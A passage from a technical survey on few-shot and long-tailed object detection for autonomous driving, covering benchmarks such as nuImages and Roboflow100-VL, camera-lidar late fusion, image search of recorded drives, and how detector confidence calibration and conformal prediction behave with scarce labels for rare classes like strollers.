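Madan and colleagues call this a problem of alignment. The pretrained detector can already recognize a truck, so the few examples teach it which vehicles this dataset counts as trucks. Some nuImages classes are hardly used outside the labelling manual, such as "pushable-pullable", which covers shopping carts, wheelbarrows and rubbish bins. The manual gives human annotators a written definition and a few pictures of each class, and Madan and colleagues propose giving the detector the same.

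A low AP can therefore come from minor errors or dangerous ones. A detector that counts a trailer as part of the truck loses AP but would cause a planner little trouble, whereas one that misses a stroller might cause a collision.

### Ten examples per class on nuImages

Madan and colleagues built a benchmark on nuImages that allows a model to be pretrained on almost any data. The model then receives K examples of each of the dataset's 18 classes and is tested on those same classes. They averaged the results over three random choices of examples. The table groups the classes by how often they occur in the full dataset, and the rarest group includes strollers, debris and pushable-pullable objects.

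| Method | Examples per class | All | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFA, pretrained on COCO's common classes | 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Grounding DINO, class names only | 0 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| Detic, class names only | 0 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 16.6 | 2.3 |
| GLIP, class names only | 0 | 17.0 | 23.4 | 19.9 | 8.4 |
| Detic, ordinary fine-tuning | 10 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
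| Detic, federated fine-tuning | 10 | 17.2 | 28.1 | 20.7 | 4.2 |
| GLIP, adjusted word vectors | 10 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| MQ-GLIP, class names and example pictures | 10 | 21.4 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 10.3 |
| Winner of the 2024 challenge | 10 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 53.4 | 20.2 |

Pretraining makes by far the largest difference among the methods that Madan and colleagues ran themselves. TFA practically failed with a small pretraining set but reached 16.1 with more pretraining data and a classifier that takes its class vectors from CLIP's text network. Ten examples added only a few points to what each model could do from class names alone.

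The methods in these rows use the ten examples differently. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the last layers of the network. Adjusting the word vectors changes only t, which starts as the vector for "stroller" and is shifted to fit the ten strollers better. MQ-GLIP changes no weights for the new classes and takes the example pictures as part of the prompt. Its mAP didn't improve with more examples (21.5, 21.4 and 21.4 for 5, 10 and 30), while the mAP of GLIP with adjusted word vectors rose from 17.8 to 20.7 over the same range.

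Federated fine-tuning keeps the detector from learning that unlabelled objects are background. For example, a picture added to the training set for its motorcycle may also show five cars that nobody labelled. Madan and colleagues first run the untuned detector on each picture. If it finds no car with a score of at least 20%, training treats cars as absent from that picture. If it finds one but nobody has labelled the cars, training ignores the car class for that picture. In a separate analysis, this method worked almost as well as knowing exactly which classes were absent (16.7 against 17.0).

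Every class had ten examples, so the number of examples can't explain why strollers and debris score so much lower than cars. Madan and colleagues suspect that the web pictures include many trucks but few strollers. Strollers and debris may also be harder to recognise. RegionCLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures without labelled boxes, scored 2.3 on nuImages and 26.4 when Madan and colleagues gave it the correct boxes, so its main problem was telling objects from background. On the rare classes, however, it reached only 3.9 even with the correct boxes.

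The choice of examples also matters. The score for strollers was 13.1 with a random draw of five examples and 18.5 with the best draw, in which the strollers were larger, sharper and less hidden.

The challenge winner more than doubled the best baseline, but the team didn't disclose its method or training data. The rules banned pretraining on nuImages and nuScenes but allowed other driving datasets, so the winning model may have trained on many labelled strollers elsewhere, and we can't attribute its score of 45.4 to learning from ten examples. The runner-up, which scored 32.6, had ChatGPT describe the example objects and kept the description that made Grounding DINO's boxes fit the examples best. The team used that description to label more objects in the training images automatically, then trained Grounding DINO on both the original and the automatic labels.

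### Objects that the web hardly shows

Nobody can rule out that a model tested on nuImages has already trained on similar street scenes. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by collecting 100 small datasets whose objects rarely appear in pretraining data. The datasets contain 564 classes in 164,149 images, including X-rays, aerial pictures and images of industrial defects, but none of their seven categories is driving. Some class names are useless as prompts because they are acronyms or depend on context, like "block" in volleyball.

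Given only class names, Grounding DINO averaged 15.7 mAP, compared with 49.2 on ODinW-13, an older collection with more familiar objects. On medical images it reached 2.1. Ten examples per class raised its average to 33.3. YOLOv8, a camera detector without language pretraining, reached at most 23.4 with the same examples and about 56 with all the training labels. Pretraining therefore still helps a lot when the objects are unfamiliar, but it doesn't replace a full set of labels.

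With the same federated fine-tuning, Detic gained 13.3 points from ten examples here (from 9.5 to 22.8) but only 2.8 on nuImages. One possible reason is that a name like "car" already gives a detector most of the information it could get from ten examples of cars. Much of the remaining difficulty on roads could come from small, distant or half-hidden objects, and ten examples help little with those.

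Written instructions helped less than the comparison with human annotators suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 13.3 with class names and 6.1 with written definitions. Another table in the paper gives 5.6 for class names, which would make the change a small gain. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 5.4 to 7.4. Both models now have successors. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that such models do badly partly because they don't report confidence scores for ranking the boxes.

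Robicheaux and colleagues also ran a challenge in 2025 on 20 of the datasets. The winner scored 50.1 with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3 for Grounding DINO. Fine-tuning methods could evidently still be improved a lot, at least on this kind of data.

### Combining a camera detector with a lidar detector

All these results concern boxes in 2D images, but a vehicle also needs to know where the object is in space. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) get the position from lidar and the class from the camera. They train a separate detector for each sensor and combine only the outputs, an approach called late fusion. The camera detector can therefore learn from labelled images that have no matching lidar data.

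Their task is long-tailed rather than few-shot. The detectors train on all the labels of 18 nuScenes classes, and a class counts as rare if it has fewer than 5,000 labelled boxes. The lidar detector is CenterPoint, the same one to which Liu and colleagues added new branches. The two sets of detections come together as follows:

1. Project each 3D lidar box into the camera image and match it with a camera box if the two overlap enough.
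2. Discard camera boxes without a lidar match, and multiply the scores of lidar boxes without a camera match by 0.4.
3. If matched boxes disagree about the class, keep the lidar position but use the camera's class and score.
4. If they agree, combine the two scores.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that, for an object of a given class c, the errors of the two detectors are independent:

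p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) · p(c | lidar) / p(c)

If 10% of candidates are strollers and both detectors give a candidate a score of 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 · 0.6 / 0.1 = 3.6 for "stroller" and 0.4 · 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.18 for "not a stroller". Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives about 0.95 for "stroller". Two moderately confident detectors produce a very confident result because each score is far above the 10% base rate. If both detectors err for the same reason, such as a van hiding half the object, 0.95 is too high.

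Before combining the two detectors' scores, Ma and colleagues adjust them with one constant per class and detector. They call this score calibration, but they choose the constants to maximise AP, and they state that the aim is to make the detectors comparable, not to produce true probabilities. They tune p(c) the same way. The fused scores could therefore rank objects well and still be far from the share of detections that are correct.

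The table shows the mAP after each addition.

| Added step | All | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| Training on broader classes as well (a child is also a "pedestrian") | 40.4 | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 |
| Camera detector | 48.1 | 78.8 | 52.9 | 16.9 |
| More labelled camera images | 52.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 23.5 |
| Score adjustment | 54.9 | 80.2 | 60.7 | 27.1 |
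| Fusion with Bayes' rule | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

Peri's thesis gives an earlier result of 51.4, 5.9 points above previous work. The 57.0 comes from a revised version of the paper that also covers newer competitors. CCF, a 2026 detector that trains on both sensors together, reached 79.8 on the frequent classes but only 9.2 on the rare ones. FOMO-3D, which also uses pretrained image models, came much closer, with 27.6 on the rare classes.

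Matching boxes in the image works much better than matching them in 3D. When Ma and colleagues used laser points to turn the camera boxes into 3D boxes before matching, the mAP fell from 57.0 to 42.9, because background points distort the boxes. When they replaced the camera detector's boxes with the true labelled ones, the mAP on rare classes rose to 73.6. This suggests that the lidar detector already locates most rare objects but usually gives them the wrong class.

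The mAP on rare classes was higher with Co-DINO, a camera detector that takes no text input, than with Grounding DINO, a vision-language model (29.2 versus 26.0). Both had trained on the available nuScenes and nuImages labels. This suggests that once a team has hundreds or thousands of labelled boxes, a strong detector without language pretraining can do as well as one with it.

The figures for single classes call for caution. Strollers reached an AP of 45.4 and emergency vehicles 28.0, but the nuScenes validation set contains so few of either that one unusual example could change the result considerably. Ma and colleagues also tuned their constants on validation data. If they tested on the same scenes, the last two steps in the table look somewhat better than they would on new roads.

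The method still fails in ways that matter for driving. If the camera detects a mostly hidden car and the lidar detector doesn't, the second step discards the car. The AP for children was 37.0 within 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that. Some of the missed children were detected but labelled as adults, since the AP for children over all distances rises from 32.1 to 44.7 when such confusions don't count as errors.

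### In the vehicle or afterwards

On a workstation graphics card, the combined system takes 360 milliseconds per frame if the two detectors run side by side, and 683 if they run one after the other. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5 metres in 360 milliseconds and 9.5 metres in 683. CenterPoint alone takes 323 milliseconds, so running the camera detector alongside it adds only 37 milliseconds if there is enough memory for both. Ma and colleagues point out that research detectors of this kind are not built for real-time use and would need further engineering.

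Peri presents long-tailed detection mainly as an offline tool for companies to search their recorded drives for rare objects to label. He argues that in an emergency manoeuvre, knowing how objects move matters more than knowing what they are.

Offline use tolerates errors that would be unacceptable on the road. If one in five search results shows a wheelchair, an annotator can dismiss the other four in a few seconds, whereas a vehicle that reacted to all five would brake unnecessarily four times.

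### Searching recorded drives

*SearchAD*, by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, measures how well this search works. Each model ranks all the test images for a query, and the score is the average precision of that ranking. The best model, NARADIO, reached a mean of 14.3 over the 90 rare categories using text queries. Searching with five example images instead of text gave at most 8.3. Fine-tuning another model, BLIP2, on the labelled training set raised its text-search score from 9.1 to 12.1.

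These results are still useful to someone who only needs a few examples. For a category with K relevant images, 18% of NARADIO's top K results are relevant on average. If 50 of the roughly 79,000 test images show a wheelchair, the top 50 results would contain about nine of them. Someone browsing at random would have to look through almost 1,600 images on average to find one.

Grounding DINO came last in text search, with a score of 5.3, although it had the best results of all the models for strollers and hydrants. The search ranks each image by its highest-scoring box, so a single confident mistake can move an image up the ranking. For example, Grounding DINO scored a car at 0.43 and a rollator below 0.23, which puts pictures of ordinary cars ahead of pictures of rollators. One search also took 21 to 23 hours, about a second per image, because the network mixes the words into the image features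 and has to process every image again for each new query. BLIP2 stores its image features once and compares them with any later query, which took 0.28 seconds with a search index. Running Grounding DINO only on the first thousand results of a BLIP2 search would take about 17 minutes.

In the most common errors, the models returned images that were related to the search term but didn't show the object itself. A search for cows returned road signs with animals on them, and a search for medical staff returned ambulances. BLIP2 also did much worse on small objects, scoring 13.5 on the largest third of the objects and 1.5 on the smallest third. It shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so an object 28 pixels wide in a 1,600-pixel-wide image ends up about 4 pixels wide. NARADIO uses 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and *SearchAD* attributes part of NARADIO's lead to this higher resolution.

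This kind of search therefore mostly finds objects that are large and easy to recognise. That may help few-shot training, since the stroller examples that improved Detic the most on nuImages were also large and unobstructed. But a test set collected with the same search will be seriously biased. It will contain few small or half-hidden wheelchairs, so a team that uses it will probably overestimate how well its detector finds wheelchairs on the road.

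## How is the calibration of a detector measured, and how many examples does that take?

A team with ten labelled strollers can use them to train a detector or to check its confidence scores, but shouldn't use the same strollers for both. Detectors usually do better on objects from their training data than on new ones, so scores that fit the training strollers may be too high for new strollers. For this reason, *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) warns against calling a detector well calibrated because its scores fit the training data. Measuring and correcting calibration both require held-out labels, which are scarce for rare classes.

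### Comparing scores with results

The basic measure comes from image classification, where a network gives each picture one class and one score. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the pictures into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here N is the number of pictures, nₘ is the number in bin m, acc(m) is the share of those that the network classified correctly, and conf(m) is their average score. The sum Σ runs over all bins, and the fraction nₘ / N weights each bin by its size.

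Accuracy is hard to compute for a detector, because it would also include all the areas that the detector correctly treated as background, and these don't appear in the output. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, therefore use precision, which depends only on the reported boxes. The resulting detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) goes back to *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020):

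D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · |prec(j) − conf(j)|

N is now the number of reported boxes, nⱼ the number in bin j, and prec(j) the precision of these boxes.

Suppose a detector reports 80 boxes with an average score of 0.9, of which 60 are correct, and 20 boxes with an average score of 0.6, of which 8 are correct. The precision is 0.75 in one bin and 0.4 in the other, so

D-ECE = 0.8 · |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.2 · |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.

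On average, score and precision differ by 16 percentage points, which papers often report as a D-ECE of 16. The detector is overconfident in both bins, but an underconfident detector with gaps of the same size would have the same D-ECE.

### How pooling hides rare classes

In the earlier example with police vehicles, slightly low scores for cars cancelled out the errors on the rare class. Even without such cancelling, errors on a rare class can have little effect on D-ECE. Suppose a detector produces 990 car detections with a precision of 0.9 and 10 stroller detections with a precision of 0.3, all with a score of 0.9. Of the 1,000 boxes, 891 + 3 = 894 are correct, so the pooled precision is 0.894 and the pooled error is only 0.006. The error for strollers is 0.6, a hundred times as large.

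Computing the error for each class and then averaging over classes gives strollers the same weight as cars. In this example, the class-wise error is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3. With many classes, the average can still be small when one class has a large error. If strollers were the tenth class and the other nine were perfectly calibrated, it would be 0.06, so a team that cares about strollers has to check their error separately.

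### Including the position of the box

D-ECE treats every box as either correct or wrong, so a box that barely passes the overlap limit counts as much as a perfect one. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), which also averages over classes:

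LaECE = (1 / C) · Σ꜀ Σⱼ (n꜀ⱼ / N꜀) · |prec(c, j) · IoU(c, j) − conf(c, j)|

C is the number of classes, N꜀ is the number of boxes that the detector assigned to class c, and n꜀ⱼ is the number of those boxes in bin j. Precision and average score are computed over the boxes in class c and bin j. IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, which is also used in mAP50. IoU(c, j) is its average over the correct boxes in that class and bin. If 80% of the stroller boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct, and the correct ones have an average IoU of 0.75, the target is 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6. These boxes add nothing to D-ECE because their score equals their precision, but they have an error of 0.2 in LaECE because their score is 0.2 above the target.

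*On Calibration of Object Detectors*, by Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, proposes LaECE₀, a variant of LaECE with no IoU limit. When the limit is 0.5, LaECE gives a box that has an IoU of 0.48 with a real car a target score of 0, as if there were no car. LaECE₀ instead compares the score with the average IoU of all boxes in the bin, where a box that matches nothing counts as 0.

One set of scores generally can't do well on both D-ECE and LaECE. On COCO, the detection transformer Deformable DETR started with a D-ECE of 12.8 and a LaECE of 13.2. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction for D-ECE, which lowered it to 0.9 but raised LaECE to 16.3. Taylor's rule keeps a box if it is likely enough to be real, so it should use the scores corrected for D-ECE. A planner that steers close past an object also needs to know how accurate the box is.

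On nuScenes, the engineer also has to state the distance limit within which a box counts as correct. A box whose centre is off by 1.5 metres is correct at the limits of 2 and 4 metres but wrong at 0.5 and 1 metre. Kuzucu and colleagues advise against averaging D-ECE over several limits, because the confidence of such a box then has contradictory targets. If this box were alone in its bin with score s, its error would be 1 − s at two limits and s at the other two, so the average would be 0.5 whatever the score.

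The overlap rule also becomes unstable for tiny objects. Shifting a 10-by-10-pixel box sideways by 4 pixels lowers its IoU to 0.43, while the same shift leaves a 100-by-100-pixel box at 0.92. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) proposes a different rule for tiny people in infrared drone images. It treats overlap as stable enough for cameras on vehicles, though a distant pedestrian may also be only a few pixels wide.

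### What the measures leave out

All these formulas average over reported boxes, so objects the detector missed don't affect them. If a test route contains 100 strollers and the detector reports ten, each with a score of 0.8, and eight are correct, D-ECE is zero even though the detector missed 92 strollers. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also criticises evaluations that consider only reported boxes, because they leave out background predictions.

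Kuzucu and colleagues therefore report calibration together with an error measure that includes missed objects. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested on COCO, found 77.3% of the objects, and 89.9% of its detections were correct. The correct boxes had an average IoU of 81.2%. The detector's confidence scores differed from the actual IoU by 19.3 percentage points on average.

The result also depends on the score threshold below which the engineer discards boxes. Most papers keep boxes with a score of at least 0.30 for D-ECE but use up to 100 boxes per image for average precision, so the two figures cover different sets of detections. In the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of five detectors at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

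Keeping more boxes can make a detector look better calibrated. Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes to a detector's output, each one pixel in size with a score of 0, which is perfectly calibrated because these boxes are always wrong. This lowered LaECE without changing average precision. Adding 900 such boxes to the 100 in the worked example would lower D-ECE from 0.16 to 0.016.

Real detectors produce many boxes like these. Taylor and colleagues kept every YOLOv8 box with a score above 0.001, which gave about 150 boxes per training image. They trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each box was real, and reported an ECE of 0.11 percentage points on the validation images. That is extremely low, but most of the boxes are presumably background with a probability near 0, so the result is weak evidence of calibration on the few boxes that a vehicle would act on.

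A detector's confidence scores can also match its precision on average while being wrong at every distance. Suppose every detected stroller gets a score of 0.6, but precision is 0.9 nearby and 0.3 far away. If half the detections are nearby and half are far away, overall precision is 0.6 and the measured calibration error is zero. Küppers and colleagues define perfect calibration more strictly, requiring score and precision to match for every class, box position and box size. In their artificial data, scores are accurate at the centre of the image and increasingly wrong towards the edges. An ordinary correction improved calibration on average but made it worse at the centre.

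Checking the stricter condition takes far more data. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* used 20 bins when it sorted detections by score alone. When it also sorted them by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, it used five bins for each of the five variables, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 combined bins. A few dozen stroller detections would leave nearly all of those bins empty.

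### Correcting the scores

Once a team knows how far off the scores are, it can fit a correction to the held-out detections. Two common methods adjust the log-odds of the score s, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a score of 0.9. They then convert the adjusted value back to a score with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

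s′ = σ(z / T)

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. In a classifier with softmax scores, temperature scaling divides the inputs of the softmax by T. For TFA, this is the same as replacing the scaling factor α with α / T, so an engineer with enough labelled data can correct a badly chosen α after training.

In the worked example, T = 2 exactly corrects the boxes with a score of 0.9. No temperature can correct the others, whose scores would have to move from 0.6 to 0.4, because temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and keeps every other score on the same side of 0.5.

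Platt scaling adds a shift:

s′ = σ(a · z + b)

With a = 0.84 and b = −0.75, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.40, which corrects both bins. But Platt scaling only allows curves of a certain shape. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which it leaves the scores miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original score never leads to a lower corrected one, and it doesn't assume a formula. Among all functions that meet this condition, it picks the one with the smallest total squared difference from the actual results (1 for a correct box, 0 for a wrong one). Where boxes with a higher score were right less often than those with the next lower score, it merges the two groups. If the 20 boxes with a score of 0.6 had been right 80% of the time and the 80 boxes with a score of 0.9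 only 75% of the time, both groups would get the overall share of 76%.

The flexibility of isotonic regression is a disadvantage with few examples. If the five highest-scoring stroller boxes in the held-out data happen to be correct, isotonic regression gives every later stroller box in that range a score of exactly 1.0. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) therefore describes Platt scaling, which has two parameters, as more suitable when data are scarce. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) also states that isotonic regression can overfit small calibration sets.

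With enough data, these simple corrections work well. Kuzucu and colleagues tested them on Deformable DETR using Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The detector's calibration error (LaECE₀) was 20.3 before correction. A single temperature for all classes didn't help (20.9). Fitting a temperature for each class and leaving out low-scoring boxes lowered the error to 12.7, Platt scaling per class lowered it to 9.6, and isotonic regression per class lowered it to 9.0. Detectors trained with special calibration terms had higher errors than those corrected with per-class Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

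The best correction method depends partly on the measure used. In one ranking from *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of correction methods, the method that came first by expected calibration error (ECE) came 19th by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the actual result. A paper that reports only ECE could therefore recommend a method that does badly on other measures.

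A global correction, fitted to all classes together, depends mainly on cars. In the example with 990 cars and 10 strollers, it would change a score of 0.9 to 0.894 for both classes, leaving the stroller scores 0.594 too high. A correction fitted to strollers alone could fix this, but fitting it requires enough held-out strollers.

The held-out data must also resemble the data the detector will be used on. The correction uses only the score (and perhaps the class), not the picture. If it maps a score of 0.9 to 75%, it will still output 75% in fog, even if only half of such boxes are correct there. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for the COCO detector on photographs from another dataset, Objects365. This raised D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 for the uncorrected detector to 14.2, whereas fitting the same method on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3.

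Corrections fitted on one driving dataset can still improve calibration on another. Oksuz and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and fitted its corrections on nuImages, then tested it on BDD100K. The corrections reduced LaECE from 26.5 to about 10, probably because the original scores were so overconfident on both datasets that lowering them helped. But a team can't know whether corrections will help in a new city unless it labels some data there.

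### What ten examples can show

Suppose a detector reports ten held-out strollers, each with a score of 0.95, and all ten reports are correct. This is weak evidence of good calibration. If the true precision at that score is p, the chance of ten correct reports in a row is p¹⁰. For p = 0.69 this chance is 2.5%, so the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.69 to 1, and three in ten future reports could still be wrong.

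| Correct detections without a single error | Lower end of the 95% interval for the true precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 72 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Scores in the middle of the range need even more data. Measuring a precision of about 0.8 to within 5 percentage points, for a single bin of a single class, takes n = 1.96² · 0.8 · 0.2 / 0.05², or roughly 250 detections.

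With few detections, the measured calibration error is also biased upwards. If a perfectly calibrated detector gives ten boxes a score of 0.8, eight are correct on average, but in any one test it may be seven or ten. The average gap between score and measured precision is 0.10, purely by chance. It would be 0.01 with 1,000 boxes, and 0.32 if each box had its own bin.

Pooling classes therefore hides the calibration errors of rare ones, but computing those errors separately for each class exaggerates them. An error of 0.10 for strollers, based on ten detections, is not evidence of miscalibration. The error of 0.6 in the earlier example is, because a detector with a true precision of 0.9 would almost never get three or fewer of ten detections right.

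Driving data contain fewer independent examples than the number of boxes suggests. The nuScenes validation part has 8 strollers, and a stroller has about 17 labelled boxes on average, so there are perhaps 136 boxes. But the boxes of one stroller come from frames half a second apart, and a detector that misjudges it in one frame will often do so in the next. If each object has m boxes and ρ is the correlation between their results, n boxes are worth about

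n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With m = 17 and ρ = 0.5, the 136 boxes are worth about 15. A study that treats them as 136 separate trials will report far too narrow an interval.

One way to handle this is to report how uncertain the correction is. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, developed a Bayesian version of the corrections that estimates this uncertainty. For a class with ten examples, the uncertainty would be large, and a planner could treat the corrected score with caution. Küppers also found that calibrated scores and positions significantly improved object tracking.

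### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids estimating a probability for each score. It produces a list of possible classes instead and guarantees how often the true class will be on it. Let ε be the share of errors that the engineer accepts, for example 5%. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this for strollers:

1. Set aside n labelled strollers that the detector didn't train on.
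2. For each of them, compute r = 1 − s, where s is the score the detector gives to "stroller". A large r means that the detector did badly.
3. Sort the n values and take the k-th smallest, with k = (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new object, put "stroller" on the list if its r is at most q.

Each of the other classes gets its own q in the same way. The method guarantees that at least 1 − ε of future strollers will have "stroller" on their list. If a new stroller comes from the same source as the n earlier ones, its r is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it ranks k-th or lower is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε.

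A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 strollers. With n = 19, k = 20 · 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest value in the set. With n = 18, k = 19 · 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th value. The guarantee then holds only if "stroller" goes on every list, which is useless. With ten strollers, the guarantee can be at most 10/11, or about 91%.

Even 19 is a bare minimum, because q then depends entirely on the worst-scoring stroller. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 strollers the team might have collected. If scores are continuous, the chance that a set gives true coverage below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

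The argument about ranks assumes that the calibration strollers and future ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. If the calibration strollers come from clear days and the new one appears in fog, its r will probably rank high and the guarantee no longer holds. Exchangeability also fails if the calibration data are consecutive frames of one stroller, or come from an image search that mostly finds large, clearly visible strollers.

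Using one q for all classes needs less data but brings back the problem with pooling. If strollers make up 1% of objects, the lists can include the true class for 95% of objects without ever including "stroller". *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), a study of plant identification, describes a trade-off between short lists and good coverage of every class. It also notes that training uses most examples of rare classes, leaving few or none for calibration.

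### Conformal methods on road images

The same method can give a margin around a box. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each edge of a predicted box was from the true edge and used the k-th smallest error as the margin. In a second version, they divided each error by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, so difficult boxes get wider margins.

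A box has four coordinates, and any of them can be wrong, so an error rate of 10% per coordinate guarantees only 1 − 4 · 0.1 = 60% for the whole box. In tests at this setting, the enlarged box fully contained the object in 69% to 75% of cases, which satisfies the guarantee but leaves at least a quarter of the objects partly outside their boxes. Guaranteeing 95% for whole boxes requires an error rate of 1.25% per coordinate, which raises the minimum from 19 calibration examples per class to 79.

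Adapting the margins made the boxes tighter with little loss of coverage. On CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, coverage fell from 72% to 70% and the average IoU rose from 44.8% to 50.6%. The detector had trained on BDD100K, so these scenes were new to it. Ries and colleagues apparently drew the calibration data from CODA as well, which a vehicle in an unfamiliar place couldn't do. They also tested only the eight classes that both datasets share, so the result doesn't apply to classes unknown to the detector.

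They combined class lists with box margins only on KITTI, where the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. On the other datasets, they expected long lists and very wide margins. Long lists can be a serious problem in practice because a planner can do little with dozens of possible classes. When Taylor and colleagues reran a conformal detector on COCO with 2,500 calibration images and a total error budget of 10%, its lists averaged between 0.75 and 67 classes, depending on the settings.

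Most of these methods guarantee something only about objects that the detector has found. The method that Taylor and colleagues reran, from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), first chooses the confidence threshold so that the guarantee also covers missed objects. Taylor and colleagues applied this step to traffic images in bad weather. Let R(τ) be the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold τ. With n calibration images, they chose the highest threshold for which

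(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 acts like an extra image in which the detector misses everything. With ε = 20%, four images would be enough if the detector missed nothing in them. But even at the lowest threshold, 11% to 18% of objects were missing from the output. At 18%, the rule requires at least 40 images, and no number of images would be enough for ε = 10%.

On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night brought this back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a vehicle to brake for.

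The vehicle also has to select the right threshold for the weather, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't reliably detect fog from the camera image. Even with the right threshold, the miss rate is an average over all objects, so a detector could meet the 20% limit and still miss every stroller.

For classes without calibration examples, *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) proposes predicting the threshold from the network's weights. The method learns how a class's weights relate to the threshold it needs from classes that have calibration data, then applies this relation to the remaining classes. On ImageNet, this raised coverage of the worst-covered class by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without making the lists longer on average. The experiments used image classifiers rather than detectors. The argument about ranks also doesn't apply to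 a predicted threshold, because that argument requires examples of the class itself.

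## Is confidence reliable on classes learned from few examples or from none?

Ten labelled wheelchairs are too few to measure how accurate a model's confidence scores are for wheelchairs, but researchers can simulate the situation using classes with plenty of labelled pictures. They train on a few pictures per class and check the scores on the rest. Most of these tests involve image classifiers rather than detectors. In the best-studied case, tuning on a few examples keeps the scores fairly accurate on the few-shot classes but makes them much too high on unseen ones. No one appears to have published ECE or D-ECE measurements for detectors on few-shot classes, in driving or elsewhere, so the evidence for detectors is indirect.

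### CLIP tuned on 16 examples per class

CLIP turns a picture into one vector and each class name into another, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a stroller". It multiplies the cosine similarity between the picture and each class by 100 and applies the softmax. This is the same kind of classifier as TFA's, but its scaling factor is much larger, so tiny differences in similarity change the score a lot. With only two classes, "stroller" scores 0.73 if its similarity is 0.01 higher than that of "shopping cart", and 0.95 if it is 0.03 higher.

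Prompt tuning adapts CLIP without changing its networks. The standard method, CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned in training. The same vectors go in front of every class name, including the names of classes that had no training examples.

Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 11 image datasets covering subjects such as car models, aircraft, pets, food, textures and satellite images. They split each dataset's classes into two halves, tuned CLIP on 16 pictures per class from one half, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on both halves. The table gives averages over the datasets, with ECE in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

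| Method | ECE, few-shot classes | ECE, unseen classes | Accuracy, few-shot classes | Accuracy, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 3.58 | 4.61 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.58 | 83.0 | 61.7 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 4.48 | 82.3 | 72.2 |
| CoOp with outlier regularisation | 2.67 | 6.49 | 83.2 | 72.0 |

Without tuning, CLIP is well calibrated on both the few-shot classes and the unseen classes. Tuning it with CoOp makes it far more accurate on the few-shot classes and keeps it well calibrated there, but triples its calibration error on the unseen classes.

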